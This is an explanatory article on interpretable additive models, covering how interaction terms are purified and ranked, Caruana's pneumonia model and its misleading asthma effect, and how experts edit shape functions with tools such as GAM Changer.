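Purification can change what a model appears to show. In a model of California house prices, the heat map of the pair term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This apparent effect disappeared after purification because it had come from the separate effects of latitude and longitude, driven by the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas.

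Purification may also explain an earlier result about random forests. In 2016, Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether the forests could learn interactions in simulated genetic data, with discouraging results. Lengerich and colleagues later purified the formulas behind the simulations. In the four formulas that contained an interaction, the interactions were equally strong, but the main effects differed by a factor of up to three. The forests had recovered the interactions more easily when the main effects were strong, so the experiment had partly measured the strength of the main effects.

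Programs that fit additive models can handle the problem in two ways. Some purify the terms during fitting, as explainable boosting machines do according to *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues, 2023). Others fit the main effects first, freeze them, and fit the pair terms only to what is left. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024) do this to avoid purification in *DNAMite*, which presents a neural additive model for predicting the timing of events such as death. Fitting in two stages may not always be enough. When Lengerich and colleagues purified a model of deaths in intensive care that had been fitted this way, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, still changed substantially. Some of that input's main effect had ended up in the pair terms.

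The assumed data distribution affects the result, as the last two columns of the loan table show. Lengerich and colleagues compare three choices: equal weight for every cell, weights from the training data, and a mixture of the two. Equal weights count combinations that may never occur, while weights from the data give an empty cell no influence on the averages. They consider the true distribution of cases the right choice but note that it is seldom known. In an additive model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the choice of weights considerably changed the size of the main effects. An auditor who reports such an effect should therefore also report the distribution used.

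### The number of combinations

The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has 46 inputs, which form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs, 15,180 triples and 163,185 groups of four. An analyst might look through a thousand heat maps, but not fifteen thousand three-way plots, which are also much harder to read.

These figures count only the choices of which inputs to combine, not the values those inputs can take. If every input were a yes/no question, there would be $2^{46}$ possible records, or about $7 \times 10^{13}$. A computer that ran the model a million times a second would need more than two years to try them all, and each extra input would double the time. Inputs with more than two values would increase the number of records further. An analyst therefore has to choose a small fraction of the combinations, either by ranking groups of inputs or by designing a set of test records that covers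 as many combinations as possible.

### Ranking pairs by what the main effects leave over

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, introduced the GA2M together with a ranking method called FAST. The idea is to fit the main effects first and then ask which pair best explains the remaining errors. The steps are:

1. Fit an additive model with main effects only.
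2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the true outcomes and the model's predictions.
3. For each pair, cut both inputs' ranges in two, which divides the plane into four quadrants, and predict the average residual in each quadrant.
4. Try every combination of cuts and keep the one that leaves the smallest squared error.
5. Rank the pairs by how much this reduces the error, and fit full pair terms for those at the top.

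In the loan model with equal groups, the four log-odds can serve as the outcomes to predict. The main-effects model predicts 2.75, 1.25, 1.25 and −0.25, so the residuals are the pair terms from the first table. One cut on each input puts each residual in its own quadrant, and the squared error drops from 2.25 to 0. The 2.25 also appears in the numerator of the H-statistic.

FAST is quick because it sorts each input into a few bins and adds up the residuals in each bin once, so testing another cut takes almost no computation. On 10,000 records with ten inputs, ranking all the pairs took less than a second, and the whole process took about ten seconds, most of it for fitting the main effects. Two other accurate methods took 1,000 to 10,000 times as long, and one took almost a week for a single run.

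The simulated function in that test had 11 interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of them at the top but put the other below a pair that did not interact. Lou and colleagues found that the missed interaction was too weak to stand out from noise. Accuracy also falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and FAST needed at least a million records for its average precision to exceed 0.7. An average precision of 1 means that every interacting pair ranks above every one that does not interact.

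Correlated inputs can produce false pairs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact and $x_6$ closely follows $x_1$, the pair of $x_2$ and $x_6$ also seems to explain the residuals. Lou and colleagues let some false pairs into the model and then fit all the selected terms together, so the true pair explains most of the pattern and the false pair's term shrinks. An analyst should therefore check the final terms, not only the initial ranking.

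Pairs of inputs are often enough for accuracy. Across ten data sets, adding them to a main-effects model reduced the error by about 16% on average for numerical outcomes and 19% for yes/no outcomes, nearly as much as a random forest did. The largest gain was in a letter-recognition task, where the error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6%. The random forest reached 6.2%, and larger groups of inputs may account for part of the gap between the two models.

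A ranking based on total error favours effects that apply to many records. Lou and colleagues measure the weight of a fitted term by its standard deviation over the data, which has the same bias. In the Christchurch earthquake model, the suspicious effect of −0.7 applied to 35 of about 5,100 sites. If the pair term were zero everywhere else, its weight would be only about 0.06. Someone looking for undesired effects should also sort terms by their most extreme value and check how many records that value applies to.

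### Covering every combination of a few values

Software testers also face too many combinations to test them all. They design a set of tests in which, for any $t$ inputs, every combination of their values occurs at least once, rather than choosing which inputs to examine. This is called $t$-way coverage. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with three settings (operating system, processor and network protocol) that have two values each. Four of the eight possible configurations are enough to cover every pair of values. Each cell of this table is one test and gives the protocol to use with that operating system and processor.

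| | Intel processor | AMD processor |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | IPv4 | IPv6 |
| Linux | IPv6 | IPv4 |

The saving is much larger with more inputs, because each test covers one combination for every group of inputs at once. For 46 yes/no inputs, there are 4,140 combinations of two values, and a single record contains 1,035 of them. The number of tests needed grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, but exponentially with $t$.

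The evidence for this method comes from records of real software failures. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn (2012) gives an example from a study of medical device recalls, in which a device failed only when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing all pairs of values would have found this fault. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports that one or two inputs triggered most failures and that larger groups triggered progressively fewer. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six variables or fewer. In several studies, tests that covered all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing did.

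These findings come from conventional software, where the conditions programmers write usually involve only a few variables. A neural network can combine all its inputs at every layer, so there is no obvious reason for it to follow the same pattern. Even for software, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) warn that nobody can know in advance how many inputs a fault will involve. Testers also have to divide continuous inputs, such as age, into groups first, and an effect may occur in only part of a group.

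Tests of a learned model also have no obvious pass or fail, because a loan model, unlike a device that stops working, always returns a plausible probability. The tester therefore needs a baseline, such as the prediction of a main-effects model, and can examine the outputs that differ from it most. A single run does not show which combination of inputs caused a suspicious output, so the tester then has to change that record's inputs back one or two at a time.

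Coverage can also describe existing data. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013) measure the share of $t$-way combinations that an existing set of tests includes. One can do the same for training data. If a bank's records include no self-employed applicants, they cover only two of the four cells in the loan table, and the model's output in the other two is a guess. Those empty cells have no residuals to rank, so they deserve a test even if no ranking method selects them.

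### Effects that need many inputs at once

Suppose the loan model subtracts 3 from the log-odds only when several yes/no inputs are all "yes". If each answer is equally likely, the functional ANOVA spreads this effect evenly over all the terms, and each term shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The affected records also become rare, especially if "yes" is an unusual answer.

| Inputs that must all be "yes" | Size of each pair term (half "yes") | Records affected (half "yes") | Records affected (one in ten "yes") |
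|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With six inputs, FAST would have to detect 15 pair terms of 0.05 each, which noise could easily hide. Even the closest model limited to main effects and pairs would lower the log-odds by about 1 instead of 3 when all six answers are "yes", and by about 0.5 when all six are "no", where the true effect is zero. Some effects have no pair terms at all. For example, if the output depends only on whether the number of "yes" answers among the six is odd or even, every main effect and pair term is exactly zero.

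Six-way coverage would include a record that triggers the penalty, but it is not guaranteed to include any particular combination of more than six inputs. A random yes/no record has a particular combination of seven answers with probability 1/128, so a few hundred random records will probably include it. For a combination of 20 answers, the probability per record is less than one in a million. Even when a test record triggers the effect, someone has to recognise one unusual output among thousands.

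### Interactions in a single prediction

All these methods summarise a model over many records. Shapley interaction values instead measure the joint effect of two inputs in one prediction. They come from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the inputs in the set $S$ keep the values from the record of interest and the others take values from background data. The interaction between inputs $i$ and $j$ is

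$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. The bracket is the familiar difference of differences, and the sum averages it over every possible group of other inputs. With only two inputs there is nothing to average. For a self-employed applicant who moved, and equally common groups in the background data, the value is −1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.25 = −0.75, which is the purified pair term for that cell.

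Such a value gives the size and sign of an interaction but does not show how the inputs work together. Oh gives an example with two inputs, each high half the time, in which two different interactions have the same Shapley interaction value of −0.25. In an OR model with both inputs high, each input makes the other unnecessary. In an AND model with only the first input high, the low second input prevents the first from having any effect.

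Oh's paper, from August 2026, proposes labels to tell such cases apart. They build on the two effects from the insurance example: what an input's value does in other people's records (its effect alone) and what it does in its own record (its effect in context). A third number is the effect of the other inputs without it. To find this, the method replaces only this input in the original record and compares the output with that for a background record. All three numbers are averages over many background records, and the labels follow from them:

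- **Inactive:** the input has no relevant effect, either alone or in context.
- **Standalone:** its effect is about the same in both.
- **Amplified:** its effect is larger in context.
- **Redundant:** its effect is smaller in context, and the other inputs make up at least half of the difference.
- **Gated:** its effect is smaller in context, and the other inputs do not make up for it.
- **Reversed:** its effect has opposite signs alone and in context.

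The four-cell loan model contains three of these, again with equally common groups.

| Applicant | Input | Effect alone | Effect in context | Effect of the other input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, self-employed | Moved | −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.75 | Amplified |
| Did not move, self-employed | Self-employed | −0.75 | 0 | +0.75 | Gated |
| Did not move, not self-employed | Did not move | +0.75 | 0 | +0.75 | Redundant |

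Self-employment lowers the odds on average but has no effect for an applicant who stayed in the same house. Staying in the same house does not raise the odds for someone who is not self-employed, because they are already as high as they can be.

Oh tested the labels on simulated data with known answers, using random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. The labels were 97–100% accurate for standalone, amplified and reversed inputs, but only 76% for gated and 74% for redundant ones. The sign and size of Shapley interaction values alone never separated gated from redundant inputs. When Oh applied the same rules to a fuller set of Shapley values, overall accuracy was 88–91%, slightly better than the new method's 86–88%. The useful part is therefore the rules, not the particular way of computing the values. The established Shapley methods were also slightly more accurate at finding which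 pairs interact.

The labels depend on the smallest effect the user considers relevant. With Oh's default threshold, a tenth of the output's standard deviation, labels for the fitted models matched those for the true functions 95% of the time. With a threshold ten times smaller, agreement fell to 60–70%. Oh has not yet tested whether the labels help people understand a model.

The method takes too much computation to use on more than selected predictions. It runs the model about three times for each pairing of an input with a background record, so explaining one prediction with 46 inputs and 100 background records takes about 13,900 runs. In Oh's tests this took one to three seconds for most models and about ten for random forests, up to 15 times as long as computing ordinary Shapley values. To find interacting pairs among many inputs, Oh first ranks single inputs by how much their effect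 changes with context, then tests pairs only among the top 12. With 50 inputs this reduced the time from 41 seconds to 4 and found just as many of the true pairs.

That first step compares each input with all the others at once, so it does not matter how many inputs take part in an effect. With the six-input penalty from the previous example, each of the six inputs has an interaction effect of about −1.45 at a record where all six answers are "yes". This is roughly thirty times the size of a pair term in the ANOVA, so the effect is easy to see there. But the analyst has to find such a record first, and if one applicant in ten answers "yes" to each question, only one in a million answers "yes" to all six.

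## What did the pneumonia model reveal, and how was it repaired?

The pneumonia model in the earlier examples originated in a 1990s study whose researchers decided their most accurate model was too risky to use on patients. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records from that study. They found the effect that had worried the original team, and others that the team had missed.

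### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, several US institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule-based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the aim as finding patients who could safely be treated at home. Home treatment would also save money, since pneumonia led to more than 900,000 US hospital admissions in 1987.

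Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared several methods on this task, including neural networks, logistic regression and a rule-learning program. The neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight, reached 0.77.

The rule learner was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This surprised the researchers, because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about it at their next meeting.

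The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Their explanation was that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. The 2015 paper presents this explanation as fact, but in Caruana's account it was the doctors' informed guess.

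If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low. The neural network was trained on the same data, so the team assumed it had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without that input, but had no way to see what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, the network might have rated them as low-risk too.

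The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model also associated asthma with lower risk, but the effect was in a single weight, which they could set to zero or make positive. On the data that Caruana and colleagues later reused, this choice lowered AUC by about 0.02.

### Training the additive model

The data cover 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The 46 inputs come from each patient's history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. Caruana and colleagues kept the 1990s split of 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing.

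They built the shape functions by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. A tree that uses one input cuts its range into a few intervals and assigns a number to each. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, adapted boosting to additive models as follows:

1. Set every shape function to zero.
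2. Choose one input and compute every patient's residual. For a yes/no outcome, this is proportional to the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals, using only that input.
4. Add the tree's values to that input's shape function.
5. Move to the next input, and return to the first after the last.
6. Stop after the number of rounds that worked best on held-out training data.

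Suppose the model starts by predicting an 11% risk for everyone, but only 8% of asthmatic patients died. Their average residual is −0.03, so the tree for asthma lowers their score. Later rounds lower it further until the residuals for asthmatic patients average about zero. The procedure reduces errors on the training data and has no information about why fewer asthmatic patients died.

The 2012 paper compared several versions of this procedure. Trees with two to four leaves, or intervals, gave errors 3–4% lower on average than splines, the smooth curves that statisticians traditionally use in additive models. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that splines captured the main trends but missed finer detail, including sudden jumps in risk at certain ages.

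The program then freezes the main effects and fits terms for the pairs of inputs that FAST ranks highest. Ordinary trees are poorly suited to this step because they choose one cut at a time. Once the main effects are in place, no single cut on one input reduces the error, so the first cut would be more or less random. Lou and colleagues therefore choose three cuts together, one on the first input and one on the second input on each side of that cut.

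Caruana and colleagues chose how many pairs to include using cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the training data held out in turn. They included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms with the 46 main effects.

Caruana and colleagues also used 100 rounds of bagging, training on a random resample of the patients in each round and averaging the results. This reduces overfitting, which is fitting accidents of the training data. They used the differences between rounds to draw error bars at every point on a curve, extending one standard deviation above and below it. They chose the standard deviation over the narrower standard error because bagging underestimates the uncertainty of complex models.

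The last step is centring. For each term, the program subtracts the term's average over the training patients, $\bar f_j$, and adds it to the constant:

$$f_j^{\text{new}}(x_j) = f_j(x_j) - \bar f_j, \qquad b_0^{\text{new}} = b_0 + \sum_j \bar f_j$$

The sums include the pair terms. Every prediction stays the same, but each term now averages zero, which makes it easier to remove.

### Accuracy

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
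|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The additive models scored highest, but the differences are small. If deaths were as common in the test set as overall, the test set had about 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.01. Comparing models on the same patients is more precise than this error suggests, but the order of the closest models could still be due to chance. The results support the claim that a readable model loses little or no accuracy on this problem. Caruana adds that the model is as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

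Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression probably comes from its finer treatment of numerical inputs. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each of these inputs into ranges, such as ages 40–54. When Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Reading the terms

The model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look at every plot. Many of the plots agree with medical knowledge. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds of death, and cancer also raises the risk considerably. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50 and rises to +0.35 by 86, so an 86-year-old has almost twice the odds of death of an otherwise similar 40-year-old.

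Asthma lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the 1990s models, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The rule learner had produced no rules about these other two conditions, and the original team had not recognised the problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, since these patients may also seek care earlier and receive more intensive treatment. They recommend editing the two terms only if further investigation confirms this. In his 2017 account, Caruana adds heart disease to the list and says he believes the neural network had learned these effects too. If so, correcting it only for asthma would have left other patients at risk.

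Missing measurements produced some of the other odd effects. Most patients had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, which marked a missing or presumably normal value, like the zeros for heart rate in the first section. The model gave these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors rarely order the test for patients who look healthy, so a zero reflects the doctor's impression of the patient. If a hospital began to test everyone, healthy patients would have real values instead of zeros and would no longer receive the lower risk that the model assigns to a zero.

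The age curve also contains details that nobody has fully explained. Risk jumps at 67 and 86, and it falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect changes in patients' activity or health insurance after retirement at around 65. The jump at 86 could mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it could be an artefact. The researchers doubt that the fall after 100 is real, because few patients were over 95 and the error bars are also consistent with a flat line. They assume that boosted trees and other accurate models contain similar jumps, which go unnoticed because nobody can read those models.

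### A surprising effect that needed no repair

The pair term for age and cancer looks at least as strange as the asthma effect, because among cancer patients it is highest for the youngest. Someone who knew only that risk should rise with age might flatten this term and make the model worse.

Caruana and colleagues kept the model's estimate for young cancer patients because the difference between childhood and adult cancers could plausibly explain it. The data include nobody under 18, so the researchers think the youngest cancer patients probably developed the disease in childhood and were still not cured as adults. Nobody tested this explanation, and the estimate probably rests on few cases, since most patients in the data were between 60 and 90.

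An asthmatic patient's low risk depends on intensive treatment, so the prediction stops being true if the hospital responds by sending the patient home. By contrast, a young cancer patient's high risk, if the explanation is right, comes from the disease itself, so admitting the patient would be a sensible response to the prediction. An unnecessary admission would still put the patient at risk, because hospitals are dangerous places for people with weak immune systems.

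Whether the asthma effect needs repair also depends on the model's intended use. Caruana points out that a health insurer forecasting deaths to set money aside would get better forecasts from the unrepaired model. The insurer's predictions do not change how doctors treat the patients, so the pattern remains true.

### Removing the asthma effect

After training, each term is a table that lists a score for every value or range of its input. The asthma table has two entries, one for "yes" and one for "no". Caruana and colleagues write that an editor can set both entries to zero, which removes the term, or change them so that asthma raises the risk. Neither repair requires retraining. InterpretML, the software library for these models, has included the editing functions scale() and sweep() since version 0.4.4, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023).

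An example shows the effect on an 82-year-old patient with asthma. The age score of +0.20 is from the published model, and the other numbers are invented. In the example, 10% of patients have asthma. Before centring, the asthma term is −0.40 for them and 0 for everyone else. Its average is −0.04, so centring changes the two values to −0.36 and +0.04. The constant is then −2.10, which corresponds to a risk of 11%. The table compares the patient with an otherwise identical patient without asthma, and gives the probability of death in brackets.

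| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| All other terms except asthma | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| Asthma term | −0.36 | +0.04 |
| **Total before the repair** | −1.56 (0.17) | −1.16 (0.24) |
| **Total with the term at zero** | −1.20 (0.23) | −1.20 (0.23) |
| **Total with the term redrawn as +0.30 and 0** | −0.90 (0.29) | −1.20 (0.23) |

If the hospital admits patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, it would send the asthmatic patient home using the original model and admit them using either repaired version.

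Setting the term to zero raises the log-odds by 0.36 for the 10% of patients with asthma and lowers them by 0.04 for the other 90%, so the average score stays the same. Without centring, deleting the term would raise the scores of asthmatic patients by 0.40 and leave the others unchanged, so the average would rise by 0.04. The shift could be much larger for other terms. If an uncentred curve lay around +1 for all patients, deleting it would lower everyone's score by about a point, including patients whose scores the editor had no reason to change.

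This guarantee applies to log-odds, but average probabilities can still shift. For example, if a term moves half the patients from log-odds of −2 to −3 and the other half to −1, their risks are 4.7% and 26.9%, which average 15.8%. Deleting the term returns everyone to −2, a risk of 11.9%. The shift is negligible for a small term like the asthma term, but anyone who removes a large term should check the average predicted death rate and adjust the constant if necessary.

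The editor intends the redrawn term to change the average score. In the example, a score of +0.30 for 10% of patients and 0 for the rest raises the average by 0.03. Centring the redrawn term again and adding the 0.03 to the constant would leave every prediction unchanged. To restore the old average, the editor would have to lower everyone's score.

### What zeroing leaves undone

Setting the term to zero gives an asthmatic patient the same predicted risk as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. This prediction is better, but it probably still understates the danger for an asthmatic patient who goes home untreated. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which reports later hand edits of the same model, calls the edit conservative for that reason.

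Researchers cannot learn from the data how high the score should be. To measure the risk that asthmatic patients face without treatment, they would have to withhold care from some of them, which would be unethical. The +0.30 in the example, which raises the predicted risk from 23% to 29%, would therefore have to come from a doctor's judgement.

Removing one term also leaves similar effects in the others. Suppose chronic lung disease and chest pain each contribute −0.2. After the asthma repair, the model would still lower the predicted odds of death by about a third for a patient with asthma and both conditions. If one of the ten pair terms included asthma, the editor would have to check that term too. Caruana and colleagues plot five of the pair terms, and none of those includes asthma.

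In the slides for another talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column before training, because the developers would then be unable to see the problem and would find it harder to correct. For example, wheezing is another of the 46 inputs. If many wheezing patients have asthma, a model trained without the asthma column could lower the predicted risk for wheezing instead. The effect would then also apply to wheezing patients who do not have asthma, and no plot would have the asthma label that had alerted the doctors. Keeping the column during training concentrates more of the effect in one term, where an editor can remove it.

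Caruana and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the repaired model. Accuracy on the same test set would be a poor measure of its safety, because the asthmatic patients in that set had also received intensive care.

### A model with over 4,000 terms

The same paper applies the method to a much larger problem, predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The training set has 195,901 patients and the test set 100,823, with 3,956 inputs for each patient. The inputs include test results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. The final model has 4,456 terms, and training it took two to three days on ten computers.

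Its AUC was 0.783, about the same as that of boosted trees and higher than that of the random forest (0.767) or logistic regression (0.752). The model remained accurate at this scale, but reading all of it was no longer practical. A group of doctors spending five minutes on each term would need under five hours for the pneumonia model and about 370 hours for this one.

Caruana and colleagues instead looked at individual patients and sorted the terms by how much each added to that patient's risk. For one patient, the model predicted a 0.93 probability of readmission. The four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. Next came large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug, which suggested a persistent infection and heart disease. For another high-risk patient, the top six terms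 were all drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of its treatment.

Such a list is easy to understand, but it covers only part of the prediction. The first patient's top six terms add up to 1.49 in log-odds. Going from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.95, so more than two thirds of the increase comes from terms further down the list. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain a prediction, and estimate that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. A doctor could read that many terms for a few patients but not for thousands.

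Sorting by added risk is also a poor way to find effects like the one for asthma, because a term that wrongly lowers a patient's predicted risk appears at the bottom of the list. The patients it affects have unremarkable predictions, so nobody has a reason to inspect them. A reviewer would have to look for the terms that lower predicted risk the most and ask whether treatment explains them.

The readmission model contains effects that treatment may explain. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many patients who visit this often are on dialysis and come to the hospital once or twice a week, and Caruana and colleagues attribute their lower risk to this regular care. If a hospital used the model to decide who could manage with fewer appointments, it might reduce the care that was keeping these patients out of hospital.

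For large models, Caruana and colleagues also suggest ranking terms across all patients. Possible measures include how much the AUC falls without the term, how well the term predicts on its own, and the largest contribution it makes for any patient. They find that combining these measures works well. The largest contribution is the most useful for finding undesired effects, because a term that matters for only a few patients barely changes the AUC. But a ranking only determines which terms people read first, so they could still miss a harmful effect of moderate size among the thousands of terms they never read.

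## What happens when experts edit a model by hand?

An editor had to change only two numbers to remove the asthma effect from the pneumonia model. But many suspicious effects are only part of a curve, such as a dip at one temperature, and the editor must decide what shape should replace them. Doctors, data scientists and engineers have made edits like this to real models, and their choices depended on their values as well as their knowledge.

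### An editor for shape functions

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presented a prototype program for editing additive models in a web browser. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes a later version and the edits that doctors made with it. The program draws one shape function at a time. The user selects part of the curve and can drag it up or down, set its scores to zero, align it with the score at either end, or replace it with a straight line.

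The user can also make the selected part rise or fall steadily. The program does this with isotonic regression, which finds the steadily rising (or falling) curve that requires the smallest squared changes, weighted by the number of records in each range of values. To make a curve rise, the method finds a score lower than the one before it, replaces both with their weighted average, and repeats this until no drops remain. The table shows each operation applied to an invented risk curve with a dip in range C.

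| | Range A | Range B | Range C | Range D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Original score | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Forced to rise | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Straight line from A to D | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| C aligned with B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forcing the curve to rise fills the dip but lowers the score of the 30 patients in range B. Aligning C with B raises the average score but lowers nobody's, so an editor who mainly fears missing sick patients might prefer it.

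After every edit, the program recalculates the accuracy, the AUC and the numbers of false alarms and missed cases. It can do this for all records, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for one group, such as women. Another panel shows whom the edit affects. For each of the other inputs, it compares the distribution of values among the affected records with the distribution in all the data, and it puts the inputs with the largest differences first. The program also saves each edit with the time and a note, so that anyone can see the reason for it and undo it. Users must confirm all their edits before they can save the model.

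### Edits to two medical models

A physician on the GAM Changer team trained an additive model on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had an AUC of 0.865. The physician then edited it during a video call with three other researchers.

Predicted risk was roughly level for temperatures between 100 and 104°F (38–40°C), except for a small dip above 103°F. The team suspected that the dip appeared because doctors had first waited to see how these children responded to fever-reducing drugs, which delayed any sepsis treatment beyond the period the model covers. The physician flattened the dip because it could make these children look healthier than they were. The curve had more small dips above 104°F, and the physician forced it to rise there. The physician wanted to avoid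 the catastrophe of a child dying because one of these dips had kept the model from raising an alarm.

Another edit concerned low blood pressure. The model uses the difference between a child's blood pressure and the normal value for the child's age. Risk should stay high when blood pressure is very low, but the predicted risk fell again below −15. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had readings below −20, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician gave all readings below −15 the same high score, 0.38. This may cause false alarms when a reading is wrong, but the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. For the same reason, the physician did not edit a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressure, even though the readings there were probably errors too.

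These edits add medical knowledge to the model, but also a preference about which errors to avoid. *Interpretability, Then What?* points out that false alarms do more harm than missed cases in prostate cancer screening, so someone editing a screening model might lower doubtful scores instead of raising them.

The team also edited the pneumonia model, in which predicted risk falls after age 100. Wang and colleagues found the same drop in boosted trees and a random forest. The doctors had no solid evidence that patients over 100 were at lower risk, and they feared the model would deprive them of care. The team therefore gave patients over 100 the same score as slightly younger patients.

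The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample. The edited model wrongly classified two more survivors as likely to die, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. Women were over-represented among the 28 because they live longer on average. The program can detect such an imbalance, but a person has to decide whether it is unfair. The edit raised these women's predicted risk, which makes the hospital more likely to admit them.

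### Seven data scientists and one curve

The team also asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. Each session lasted about an hour. The participants had answered an advertisement on the InterpretML library's message board, so they already worked with additive models and may have been more enthusiastic than most. All seven gave the program the highest rating for enjoyment.

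Several of the experts already corrected models at work in other ways, such as deleting inputs or retraining with different settings. Two who worked in finance had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, and these patterns can lead to explanations that make no sense.

The participants disagreed about the curve for debt-to-income ratio. The score for repaying the loan rose as the ratio went from 0 to 3%, levelled off, and then fell between 8% and 40%. One suggested task was to raise the low scores at the left end. Five participants thought those scores made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans.

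Two of the five participants raised the scores anyway. One expected other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, to capture inexperience, and the other did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked a finance expert first. A fourth kept the rise and only smoothed small bumps, which they attributed to overfitting.

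The argument about open accounts is doubtful because the training program fits all the curves together. The debt curve should therefore already exclude the effect of the number of accounts, unless the two inputs are strongly correlated. The wish not to punish people without debt is a value judgement, so no data could refute it.

One of the two participants who raised the scores also worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another participant thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. But a developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the expected curves also imposes their own expectations, and may leave no record of it. GAM Changer's edit history would help an auditor, but the researchers acknowledge their safeguards cannot stop someone from adding a harmful bias on purpose.

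### Rebuilding pair terms in the earthquake model

All the edits so far changed the curve of a single input. Hsiao and colleagues also edited pair terms in their model of the Christchurch earthquake. They changed the curves for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river, along with the three pair terms that combine these inputs. They chose these inputs because they affect the predictions strongly and physics predicts the direction of each effect. The procedure was:

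1. Mark the parts of each curve that agree with soil mechanics. For groundwater, this excluded depths of less than 0.7 metres and depths between 1.0 and 1.5 metres.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve to the remaining points and use it to replace the original. Such a curve only rises or only falls, and it levels off at both ends.
3. For each pair, add the two new curves together and rescale the sum to the range of the original pair term.
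4. Compare the original and rebuilt pair terms cell by cell on a 30 × 30 grid, and replace a cell if the difference exceeds 40% of the original term's range.

In symbols, the new curve for one input and the unscaled term for a pair are

$$f'(x) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-a(x-b)}} + d, \qquad f^{\text{new}}_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = f'_j(x_j) + f'_k(x_k)$$

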